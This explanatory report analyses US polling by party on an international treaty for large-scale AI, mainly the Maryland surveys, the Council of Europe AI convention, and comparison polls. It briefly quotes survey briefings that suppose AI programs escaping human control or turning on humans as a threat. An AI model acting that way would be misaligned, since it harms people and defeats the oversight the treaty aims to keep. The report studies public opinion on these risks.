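# American public support for an international treaty on large-scale AI, by party

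## What an AI treaty is and how surveys measure support for one

In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, asked American registered voters whether the United States should work with other nations on an international treaty to regulate large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) programs. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that 77% were in favour, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. The party gap, which is the percentage of Democrats in favour minus that of Republicans, was 13 points.

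No international treaty on AI was open for signature when these voters were surveyed, so they were probably not thinking of an existing one. The one that has appeared since deals mostly with other matters. Unlike most poll respondents, these voters had just read a briefing and arguments on both sides. Their answers therefore indicate what voters think after some explanation, and only indirectly what they think without it.

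### What makes an AI program "large-scale"

The researchers described the programs to voters as highly intelligent, with advanced capabilities and a high level of autonomy, but gave no figure for size. They also told voters that some experts warn humans might lose control of such programs, and that other experts find this fear unrealistic. Officials who write rules tend to want something they can count, and they usually choose compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

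An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. The numbers start out random, so the model is useless at first. During a training run, the developer's chips process text, images and other data, measure the error in the model's predictions, and slightly adjust the numbers to make later predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips in a data centre that supplies them with electricity and cooling. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

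The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Regulators treat a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" by default once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A leading AI chip of the 2023 generation sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in real use, so one chip would need nearly 800 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about 29 days. The largest developers' training runs now go well beyond it.

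Training runs of that size are attractive to regulate by treaty because few organisations can afford them, and the chips and power lines they need are hard to hide. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. A better training method can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. The proposal that Kull and colleagues tested covered the use of large-scale AI programs as well as their development, so measuring the compute used in training would address only part of it.

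### Treaties and executive agreements

In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states, whatever its title. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that require the Senate's approval.

In the United States, the president's negotiators first agree on a text with other governments. The president or a delegate then signs it, which signals an intention to join, but the treaty's main obligations do not yet apply. Next, the president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings and propose conditions. The full Senate then votes, and the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, so 34 opponents can block a treaty. If the Senate consents, the president may ratify the treaty, which formally binds the country. The House of Representatives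 does not vote on the treaty itself, though both houses would probably have to pass a law before, for example, foreign inspectors could enter a private company's data centre.

Neither party has close to 67 Senate seats, so a treaty needs votes from senators in both. Support by party is therefore more informative than the national total of 77%.

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. Some rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and others on an earlier statute or on approval by ordinary majorities in the House and Senate, the route Congress uses for most trade deals. Other countries can hold the United States to an executive agreement just as they can to a treaty. It is often weaker at home, because a president acting alone cannot appropriate money for a new international agency or override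 a statute, and a successor can withdraw comparatively easily. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since taken it out twice.

Pollsters seldom explain any of this, and a respondent who favours "a treaty" may well have no preference between the two routes. The Maryland voters also had no finished text to judge; they endorsed an effort to create a treaty, which is the start of the procedure.

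### The binding AI treaty that already exists

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Older international law, such as human rights law, also applies to governments' use of AI, and the EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU. No binding global agreement has yet been written specifically for large-scale AI programs.

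The convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) defines an AI system as, roughly, any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't depend on size, so it covers a program that ranks applicants for welfare benefits as well as the most powerful models. States that join must maintain measures on transparency, oversight, accountability for harm and the protection of democratic processes, among other things, but they choose the measures themselves.

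States have the most discretion in how they deal with private companies. A state must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from all other private activity, but it can do so either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join. Each state announces its choice in a declaration. Norway has chosen to apply the convention's own principles, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

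The convention also has wide exclusions. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers train AI systems before releasing them, so the training of large-scale AI is largely exempt. Governments have only a weaker duty to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

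The Council of Europe's AI convention has gained signatures faster than ratifications. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed on the opening day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United Kingdom, Israel and the EU have also signed, and Canada and Japan did so in February 2025. China and Russia have not signed.

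The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified in May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council's list for the first days of November shows no third ratification. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if three more governments ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027.

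Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay in ratification. Parliaments and ministries take time. Governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of member governments that would interpret the convention, could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, particularly if rivals do not take on similar duties at the same pace. Meanwhile, signing already earns a government some credit abroad. It also has slight legal weight, since a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

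The convention falls short of the treaty that Kull and colleagues described to voters. In their version, governments would agree on rules to ensure that human operators can always shut a large-scale AI program down and that hackers cannot easily take it over. An international agency would inspect national projects, and member states would have to disclose information about them. The convention has no inspectors. Each state appoints its own oversight body and reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, then periodically. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and Portfolio notes that the conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could add stricter rules on large-scale AI later. Still, American support for an inspected, enforceable treaty does not show support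 for the convention, and the American signature on the convention does not partly deliver the treaty voters favoured.

### How to read a poll on the subject

Some surveys of AI policy cover all adults, while others cover only registered voters, a group that excludes non-citizens and is older and more educated on average. Registered voters are the more relevant group for predicting how senators will behave, but surveys of all adults better describe what the country thinks.

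How the pollster finds people matters more. In a random sample, the pollster draws names or addresses by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so almost everyone has a known probability of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The Maryland researchers used an opt-in panel. Their supplier invited members of a pool of more than nine million and filled quotas to get the right mix of people. The researchers then weighted the answers by age, gender, education, income, race, region and party, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits it includes, so the results may still be skewed if, for example, people who take online surveys are unusually interested in technology.

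The margin of error measures how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of random sampling alone. For a random sample of n people of whom a share p say yes, the conventional 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that margin of the true figure.

| People asked | Margin if 50% say yes | Margin if 80% say yes |
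|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.5 points |
| 3,610 | ±1.6 points | ±1.3 points |

The bottom row matches the size of the Maryland sample, for which Kull and colleagues state an interval of 1.3 to 1.8 points. Heavy weighting widens these margins because some respondents then count much more than others. The formula also assumes a random sample. When applied to an opt-in panel, it leaves out the error that a larger sample would not reduce.

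A rough calculation shows how much the second kind could matter. If one respondent in ten was clicking through for the reward and always chose the favourable answer, removing those people would lower support from 77% to about 74%, with Republicans at 68% and Democrats at 82%. The party gap would grow from 13 points to just over 14, because careless answers push both parties towards the same number. There is no evidence that the real share was one in ten. A panel's faults would have to be very large to reverse a result like this one, but on a question that splits 52 to 48 they could easily determine which side appears to be ahead.

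Results by party are less precise than the national total because each party is only part of the sample. A poll of 1,000 adults might include 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats. If 71% of one group and 84% of the other are in favour, the margins of error are about 5 and 4 points. The margin on the 13-point gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or nearly 7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 6 to 20 points. Two polls of that size could find gaps of 8 and 16 points through sampling error alone. With 1,200 people from each party, the margin on the gap falls to a little over 3 points.

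The measured gap between the parties also depends on how pollsters classify independents. Around four in ten American adults call themselves independents when first asked, but many pollsters then ask whether they lean towards a party, and most say they do. Some firms count these "leaners" with the party they lean towards, leaving a small group of pure independents, while others count them all as independents. Leaners tend to be less partisan than people who name a party at first, so this choice alone can change the gap. In a hypothetical survey, a treaty has the support of 68% of self-described Republicans and 77% of Republican leaners, and of 86% of self-described Democrats and 80% of Democratic leaners. Each party has twice as many identifiers as leaners. A firm that counts leaners with the parties would report support of 71% among Republicans and 84% among Democrats, a gap of 13 points.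 A firm that leaves them out would report 68% and 86%, a gap of 18 points, from the same answers.

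## The 2024 survey that put a treaty on large-scale AI to American voters

The Maryland researchers surveyed 3,610 registered voters online between 16 and 23 February 2024, using a method that Kull and colleagues call a policymaking simulation. Voters make their recommendation only after reading a briefing and arguments, roughly as a member of Congress might after a hearing. Experts from each side of the AI debate reviewed the whole text beforehand, and the researchers revised it in response. They also tested whether people with a high-school education could follow it.

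The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full questionnaire with results, contains nine proposals. The researchers split the 3,610 voters at random into thirds so that each voter judged seven of them. Two of the thirds, about 2,400 people, judged the treaty on large-scale AI. All of them saw it last, after proposals on government testing of AI programs, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and a new federal AI agency.

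Half of these people had just been asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which fire on targets without a human decision. Those who endorsed that treaty may have endorsed a second AI treaty to be consistent. The weapons question could also have lowered support, because it introduced the objection that countries that refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, gain an advantage over those that comply. The researchers published only the combined result for both groups, so the net effect is unknown, but it is probably modest. If the weapons question raised support by 6 points among those who answered it, it raised the combined figure by only 3.

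The researchers did not ask voters for their opinion of the treaty before the briefing, so there is no way to know how many changed their minds as they read it.

### The treaty as voters read it

The proposed treaty would set agreed safety rules and create an agency to inspect national projects and help fix any problems. The rules aimed to ensure that large-scale AI programs could be reliably shut down, were protected against hacking and misuse, and caused no major unintended harm. Member nations could add regulations as the technology changed. They would have to disclose information and accept inspections, and non-members would face pressure to do the same. The proposal drew on 2023 suggestions from OpenAI, the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

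The treaty put to voters concerned safe operation and would not have banned or paused anything. The description gave no measure of the AI's size, and it left out the cost, the penalties for members that broke the rules, and whether China would join. Voters who favoured the treaty may have made quite different assumptions about these details.

The briefing was somewhat tilted towards concern. Voters read that some experts warn of losing control of AI and that others dismiss those warnings. They then read that more than half the AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. The questionnaire's footnote cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts for this figure. Another paragraph warned of hacking and misuse. The researchers also told voters that the proposal resembled existing treaties on nuclear and biochemical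 weapons. That comparison is partly flattering, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body.

Voters next rated one argument on each side. The argument in favour was that the world is so connected that one country's AI problem can quickly become everyone's, and no country can prevent this alone. Its examples were attacks on power grids, deepfake campaigns in other countries' politics, and AI programs that see humans as a threat and turn on them. Overall, 85.4% of voters found this argument "very" or "somewhat" convincing, including 83.5% of Republicans and 87.2% of Democrats.

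According to the argument against the treaty, AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon because businesses develop most of it and can do so almost anywhere there are computers. A global agency with the right to enter companies and inspect their property would, on this argument, violate national sovereignty and surely abuse its power. The argument convinced 57.9% of voters, including 61.5% of Republicans and 53.8% of Democrats. Only 21.8% of voters found it very convincing, compared with 47.5% for the argument in favour.

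The two percentages add up to 143.3, so at least 43.3% of voters found both arguments convincing. By the same arithmetic, at least 34.5% of all voters and 32.5% of Republicans found the sovereignty argument about intrusion by a foreign agency convincing but still favoured the treaty.

Voters also read only two arguments about the treaty on large-scale AI, compared with ten about government testing of AI programs and four about the weapons treaty. Neither of the two included the obvious objection that rivals might stay out or cheat while the United States complied. In the weapons section, that objection was part of an argument that 54.1% found convincing, but 80.9% still favoured the weapons ban. A majority might therefore still have favoured the treaty on large-scale AI if voters had read the objection there too. But AI has far more commercial value than autonomous weapons, and voters might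 worry more about giving a rival the lead in it.

### The verdict

The table shows the Program for Public Consultation's main results as percentages. Voters rated the treaty's acceptability from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable", before they gave their final answer.

| | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for is convincing | 85.4 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
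| Argument against is convincing | 57.9 | 61.5 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| Acceptability 0–4 | 15.8 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 19.2 |
| Acceptability 5 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 22.9 |
| Acceptability 6–10 | 66.7 | 60.1 | 75.4 | 57.9 |
| In favour | 76.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Opposed | 22.9 | 28.8 | 15.8 | 28.1 |

Some of this support was lukewarm. Among Republicans, 71.0% favoured the treaty but only 60.1% rated it above 5, so at least 10.9% favoured it while rating it just tolerable or worse, or giving no rating. The same was true of at least 8.2% of Democrats and 13.1% of independents. The actual shares could be higher, because some people who rated the treaty 6 or more may have opposed it on the final question. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 12.6 points on the final question, but 15.3 points in the share rating the treaty above 5.

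Only 0.5% gave no answer to the final question, so people with no real opinion apparently picked a side. They probably leaned towards the treaty, because they had just found the argument in favour more convincing. An opposing campaign could most easily win over these voters. Even so, 60.1% of Republicans rated the treaty above 5, so a majority of them supported it even without counting the lukewarm supporters.

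The treaty ranked seventh in popularity among the survey's nine proposals. Support ranged from 72.2% of voters for a rule making AI companies disclose how they trained their programs to 85.6% for a ban on distributing pornographic deepfakes without consent. That is a narrow range for proposals that differ so much, perhaps because voters wanted AI regulated and were not particular about the method, or because reading a respectable case for a proposal inclines people to accept it.

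Voters did apparently distinguish between the arguments they read, though. Only 40.7% found the argument against the pornography ban convincing, while 67.6% were convinced that compulsory disclosure of training data would amount to an unconstitutional search. Their judgments varied less across the proposals than across the arguments.

The party gap was about 2 points on the three deepfake proposals, but 12.6 points on the treaty on large-scale AI, 12.5 on a new federal AI agency and 13.6 on disclosure of training data. Since the gap on the treaty was almost the same as the gap on a domestic regulator, Republicans were not unusually hostile to international action on AI. The weapons treaty is further evidence of this, because the gap there was only 8.3 points even though the text gave enforcement to a United Nations agency, which might have put Republicans off.

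### Support by type of district

The researchers also grouped voters by the political leaning of their congressional district. They used the Cook Partisan Voting Index, which compares a district's vote in presidential elections with the national vote.

| District | In favour |
|---|---|
| Very red (Republican) | 69.7% |
| Somewhat red | 75.4% |
| Lean red | 79.8% |
| Lean blue (Democratic) | 75.8% |
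| Somewhat blue | 73.8% |
| Very blue | 79.0% |

Support was lowest in the reddest districts and slightly higher in districts that lean Republican than in any other type, so it did not rise steadily from red to blue. The uneven pattern is probably noise. Kull and colleagues could identify the district of only 72% of respondents, or about 1,730 of the voters who answered the treaty question. If these voters were divided evenly among the six district types, each type had about 290 people and a margin of error of about 5 points, and the difference between any two types had a margin of about 7 points. The 9.3-point gap between very red and very blue districts exceeds that margin, but the 6-point gap between "lean red" and "somewhat blue" districts does not.

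These figures cover everyone in a district, including the Democrats in very red ones, so they don't show separately what Republican primary voters think.

### How precise the party gap is

The 1.3 to 1.8 points that Kull and colleagues state as the survey's margin of error seem to come from applying the random-sample formula to each proposal in turn. It gives 1.3 points for government testing, which all 3,610 voters judged and 80.5% favoured, and 1.8 points for disclosure of training data, which about 2,400 judged and 72.2% favoured. For the treaty on large-scale AI the calculation is

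1.96 × √(0.766 × 0.234 / 2,407) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The stated range therefore allows for the smaller number of people who answered the question, but apparently not for weighting. In 2025 the researchers used a more cautious formula, √((1 + variance of the weights) / n), which assumes an even split of opinion and widens the range when the weights are uneven. For 2,400 people, that formula would give 2.0 points if everyone counted equally, and more if the weights were uneven.

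Respondents to the 2024 survey did not count equally. Kull and colleagues report a median weight of 1.5 and a mean of 2.0, so a minority of voters counted for much more than the rest. They do not report the variance of the weights, which is needed to calculate how much the weighting widens the margins of error. As a rough guide, if the logarithms of the weights followed a bell curve, the margins would be a third wider, because the mean is a third higher than the median. The margin on the 76.6% support for the treaty would then be about 2.3 points. This hardly matters for the national result but matters more for the party gap.

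The gap before rounding is 83.6 − 71.0 = 12.6 points. If each party made up 40% of the 2,407 voters, there were 963 people in each, and the margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 963 + 0.836 × 0.164 / 963) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The published results provide a check on the 40% assumption. Support was 71.0% among both Republicans and independents, so Democrats must have made up about 44% of the weighted total for the national figure to reach 76.6%. Results for other proposals imply that Republicans made up about 41% and independents about 15%. Independents were so few that the researchers must have counted most leaners with the parties, which may have narrowed the gap between the parties.

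Counting only sampling error, the true gap was probably between 9 and 16 points, or between about 8 and 18 after allowing for weighting as above. In either case, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, and at least two-thirds of Republicans were probably in favour. Neither range accounts for the errors of an opt-in panel, which might have missed, for example, Republicans who distrust universities and would never take such a survey.

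### Whether voters endorsed an inspection agency

Kull and colleagues wrote in the summary of their findings that three-quarters of voters favoured an international organisation with "intrusive powers" over large-scale AI projects. That phrase does not appear in the questionnaire. The final question was whether voters favoured the United States actively working with others to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". Neither that question nor the one-sentence reminder of the proposal just before it mentioned an agency, inspections or disclosure.

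For the weapons treaty, by comparison, the reminder did repeat that a UN agency would enforce the ban and that members would have to open their weapons systems to inspection. With those terms in front of them, 80.9% of voters were in favour. So American voters do not seem to reject inspection automatically.

The summary has a reasonable defence. Voters had read a full description of the agency a minute or two earlier, and the researchers had introduced the arguments by asking whether the country should pursue a treaty "to establish an agency". The argument against the treaty was almost entirely about the agency's power. Attentive voters would have known that inspections were part of the proposal, though those who skimmed might have answered only the last sentence, which was easier to support.

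According to the press release from the Program for Public Consultation, 77% favoured an international agency that would develop standards for large-scale AI and inspect whether countries met them. In the questionnaire, however, member nations write the rules, and the agency only monitors, inspects and helps with repairs. The researchers did not ask voters about an agency with the power to set rules for the United States, which would be a much larger transfer of authority.

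The reminder also described the United States as already "actively working with other nations" on such a treaty. This was probably shorthand for the proposal, but some voters may have taken it for existing policy, and people often view a policy more favourably when they think it is already under way. The safest reading is that 77% of voters favoured negotiating a treaty after reading a description that included inspections. It is unknown how many would accept inspections of American companies if asked about them separately.

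### The weapons treaty again in 2025

The researchers ran another AI survey, of 1,202 adults, from 30 July to 7 August 2025. They dropped the question about a treaty on large-scale AI but repeated the one about a weapons treaty, with the same briefing and four arguments, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74%. It barely changed among Republicans, from 77% to 75%, but fell from 85% to 77% among Democrats and from 78% to 63% among independents.

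Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall fall of 7 points, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. Among Democrats the fall was 8 points, with a margin of about 4. Among independents it was 15 points, with a wider margin of around 8 because they made up only about 15% of the 2025 sample, perhaps 180 people, but chance is still unlikely to explain a fall that large. The 2-point change among Republicans could easily be chance.

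*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the Program for Public Consultation, describes the 2025 result as a small decline in support since 2024. That reading assumes that the two samples represent the same kind of people, which they probably do not. The 2024 sample consisted of registered voters from one supplier, Precision Sample, while the 2025 sample consisted of adults, registered to vote or not, from several panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege.

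The 2025 sample probably included more people who pay little attention to the news than the 2024 sample of registered voters did, especially among independents. The share of respondents who had read or heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI rose from 3.7% in 2024 to 9% in 2025, and from 7.6% to 21% among independents. Americans are unlikely to have become less aware of AI in the eighteen months between the surveys.

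Suppose that a quarter of adults are not registered to vote, and that support among registered voters stayed at 81%. Support among unregistered adults would then have to be about 53% for the total to fall to 74%. That is low, but unregistered adults are plausibly less supportive than registered voters, who are more educated on average. In the 2025 results, 69% of people with no more than a high-school education favoured the weapons treaty, compared with 87% of those with postgraduate degrees. The change in the population surveyed probably accounts for some of the fall but not all of it.

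The researchers also describe stricter checks on respondents in 2025, such as removing people who raced through the questions or claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. For 2024 they mention only the supplier's own validation of its panel members. Removing more careless respondents could by itself have lowered support slightly.

Republicans also moved differently from everyone else on the domestic proposals. Their support for government testing of AI programs rose from 76% to 84% while Democrats' fell from 88% to 81%, so a 12-point Democratic lead in support became a 3-point Republican lead. Support for audits and disclosure of training data shifted in a similar way. Republicans may be more comfortable with federal power over AI companies when their own party holds it, and Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025. The new panels may also have included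 a different kind of Republican. In 2024 Republicans were the least likely to have heard "a lot" about AI (22%), and in 2025 they were the most likely (34%).

### The treaty on large-scale AI again in 2026

In February 2026 the researchers asked about large-scale AI again, in a national survey of 2,509 adults. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 77% in favour of the treaty, including 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. National support was the same as in 2024, but it rose 7 points among Republicans and fell about 2 points among Democrats, narrowing the party gap from 13 points to 4.

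The table shows all the proposals that the researchers put to national samples in both 2024 and 2026. Each cell gives total support, with support among Republicans and Democrats in brackets.

| Proposal | Feb 2024 | Jul–Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77% (71, 84) | — | 77% (78, 82) |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% (77, 85) | 74% (75, 77) | 79% (81, 82) |
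| New federal AI agency | 74% (68, 81) | — | 80% (79, 85) |
| Government testing of new AI programs | 81% (76, 88) | 79% (84, 81) | 78% (78, 82) |
| Government audits of AI programs | 77% (74, 82) | 78% (82, 78) | 74% (73, 77) |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% (83, 85) | 80% (83, 81) | 86% (89, 88) |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% (83, 86) | 80% (83, 78) | 82% (85, 83) |

Support for the weapons treaty was back at 79% in the 2026 survey, so the lower figure in 2025 was not the start of a steady decline. If including unregistered adults and using new panels fully explained the 2025 drop, support should have stayed low in 2026, when the survey again covered all adults and drew on Cint, Dynata and Prodege. Either opinion dipped and recovered, or the 2025 sample was unusual. The question had also changed slightly, from a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" to a ban on AI-powered weapons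 that fire "without a direct human command".

It is less clear that the parties really converged on large-scale AI. The researchers give a margin of error of 2.9 points for the 2026 survey, although an unweighted random sample of 2,509 would have a margin of only 2.0. Either the weights varied a lot or fewer people answered each question. Scaled up to match, the margin on the 4-point party gap in 2026 is about 5 points, so the parties may not have differed at all that year. The gap narrowed by nearly 9 points between the two surveys. Even with generous allowances for weighting, the margin on that change is about 7 points, so sampling error alone probably did not cause it.

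But the population and the panels had changed since 2024, as they had for the weapons question. The researchers may also have presented the treaty differently. Their announcement quotes the final question, which is almost unchanged, but does not describe a briefing on large-scale AI or the arguments for and against. If respondents saw a shorter version in 2026, Republicans may have been more favourable because they had not just read about foreign inspectors entering private companies. Republican support for a new federal AI agency rose even more, from 68% to 79%, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to treaties.

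Support may instead have fallen among independents. Both parties were above the national figure of 77% in 2026, so independents must have been below it. If they again made up about 15% of the sample, their support was near 60%, compared with 71% in 2024. They may just have been less engaged with the subject, as independents were in 2025.

From 27 May to 25 June 2026, the Program for Public Consultation also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and found majorities in both parties for the treaty on large-scale AI in every one. Support ranged from 63% to 85% among Republicans and from 70% to 89% among Democrats. Much of that spread may be chance. A district sample of 400 might include 170 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Across 28 such samples, the highest and lowest results would differ by well over 10 points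 even if opinion were the same everywhere.

The lowest result is therefore more informative than the range. Even where Republicans were least favourable, nearly two-thirds of those surveyed supported the treaty. However, the researchers chose these places because elections there are close, so they left out solidly Republican states, where a senator has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. They also chose the topics in the series because earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties on them. This does not affect the treaty results, but it means that the many popular proposals in the series are not a fair sample of how often Republicans and Democrats agree.

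## What other surveys find, and why the party gap changes with the question

Few American pollsters have asked about an international agreement on AI, and their results range from a near tie to 85% in favour of cooperation. In most of these surveys Republicans were somewhat less supportive than Democrats, but in a May 2026 Fox News poll the two parties took opposite sides.

In that poll, 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% preferred it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans chose independence, and independents split evenly. The party gap was therefore about 20 points, compared with 13 in the 2024 Maryland survey and 4 in the 2026 one. If each party supplied about 400 of the 1,002 respondents,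 the margin of error on the Fox gap is about 7 points.

The poll's method gives no reason to dismiss it. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran it together from 15 to 18 May. They drew names at random from a national voter file and reached 744 people by telephone and 258 by text message, whereas the Maryland researchers used opt-in panels. The Fox respondents were not hostile to regulation either. 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats.

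### The surveys side by side

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found a smaller party gap. The institute advocates a cautious approach to AI, so it has a stake in the result. In the survey, 55% favoured coordinating with allies on standards and 26% were opposed. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans, each party's lowest figure on the 15 measures for which the institute compares the two. Since the national figure equals the Democratic one, independents must have been more favourable than either party, probably around 60%.

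The highest figures come from a YouGov poll for two other organisations with an interest in the answer: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with communications. According to 余's Chinese-language news report *民意反差*, 79% of registered voters said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats related to nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism served American security. Asked to choose, 85% preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as fast as possible. Democrats were clearly more favourable than Republicans, but about three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation.

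Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust to run advanced AI. Two older polls are also relevant. One, by the AI Policy Institute, appeared in TIME in 2024. The other, by the conservative America's New Majority Project, is undated but probably from about 2023, since its summary mentions the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as a possible model for future laws.

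The table paraphrases the questions except where it uses quotation marks. It includes the two national Maryland surveys for comparison.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | All | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, via Balara | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters, random sample | Should the US coordinate with other countries or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently | about 40% | about 60% | 50% |
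| AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Support or oppose coordinating with allies on standards | 55% support, 26% oppose | 49% | 55% | — |
| YouGov for two advocacy sponsors, via 余 | 10–14 Sept 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Does working with China on catastrophic threats, including AI, serve US security? | 79% yes | about 75% | higher | — |
| Same poll | Same | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the race as fast as possible? | 85% work with China | about 75% | higher | — |
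| RAND, in Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025; 2,000 adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | Over half of those naming an option chose a multinational or public–private partnership | — | — | — |
| Maryland | Feb 2024; 3,610 registered voters, opt-in | Favour or oppose working on a treaty, after a briefing | 77% favour | 71% | 84% | 71% |
| Maryland | Feb 2026; 2,509 adults, opt-in | Nearly the same final question | 77% favour | 78% | 82% | — |
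| *Older:* AI Policy Institute (advocacy), via TIME | June 2024; 1,040 people | Use the US lead to restrain every country, or build fast to outpace China? | 50% restrain, 23% outpace | — | — | — |
| *Older:* America's New Majority Project (conservative) | About 2023 | Trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI? | 74% do not | 82% do not | 66% do not | 75% of swing voters do not |

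Of these pollsters, only the Maryland researchers asked about a binding treaty with inspections. Fox asked about coordination in general, which could mean anything from a yearly conference to a common regulator. The AI Policy Institute asked only about allies, which leaves out China. YouGov asked about working with China but did not specify what the two governments would sign.

### What the RAND study measured

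Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found broad support for oversight. They asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. They then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public–private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

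The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as having no opinion, though it may also include people who distrust every institution on the list. Of those who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. But a public–private partnership can be entirely American, so this share overstates support for international control. The question was also about who should operate the systems, and someone could want American companies to run them under rules shared with other countries.

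The study is more useful for what it says about the people who choose each option. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" while holding other traits constant. For a respondent with scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the model has the form

ln(P(option) / P(none of the above)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each extra point on the ten-point scale for the importance of monitoring is associated with 1.23 times the odds of choosing the multinational partnership (coefficient 0.208, e^0.208 = 1.23). Concern about China leading in AI has no statistically significant association with choosing the partnership (coefficient −0.046), but it is associated with higher odds of choosing the US government (0.135) or private firms (0.108).

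Subtracting one coefficient from another compares two options directly. Each extra point of concern about China multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by e^(−0.046 − 0.135) = 0.83. Those odds would be about 60% lower for someone who rates that concern at 10 than for someone otherwise similar who rates it at 5.

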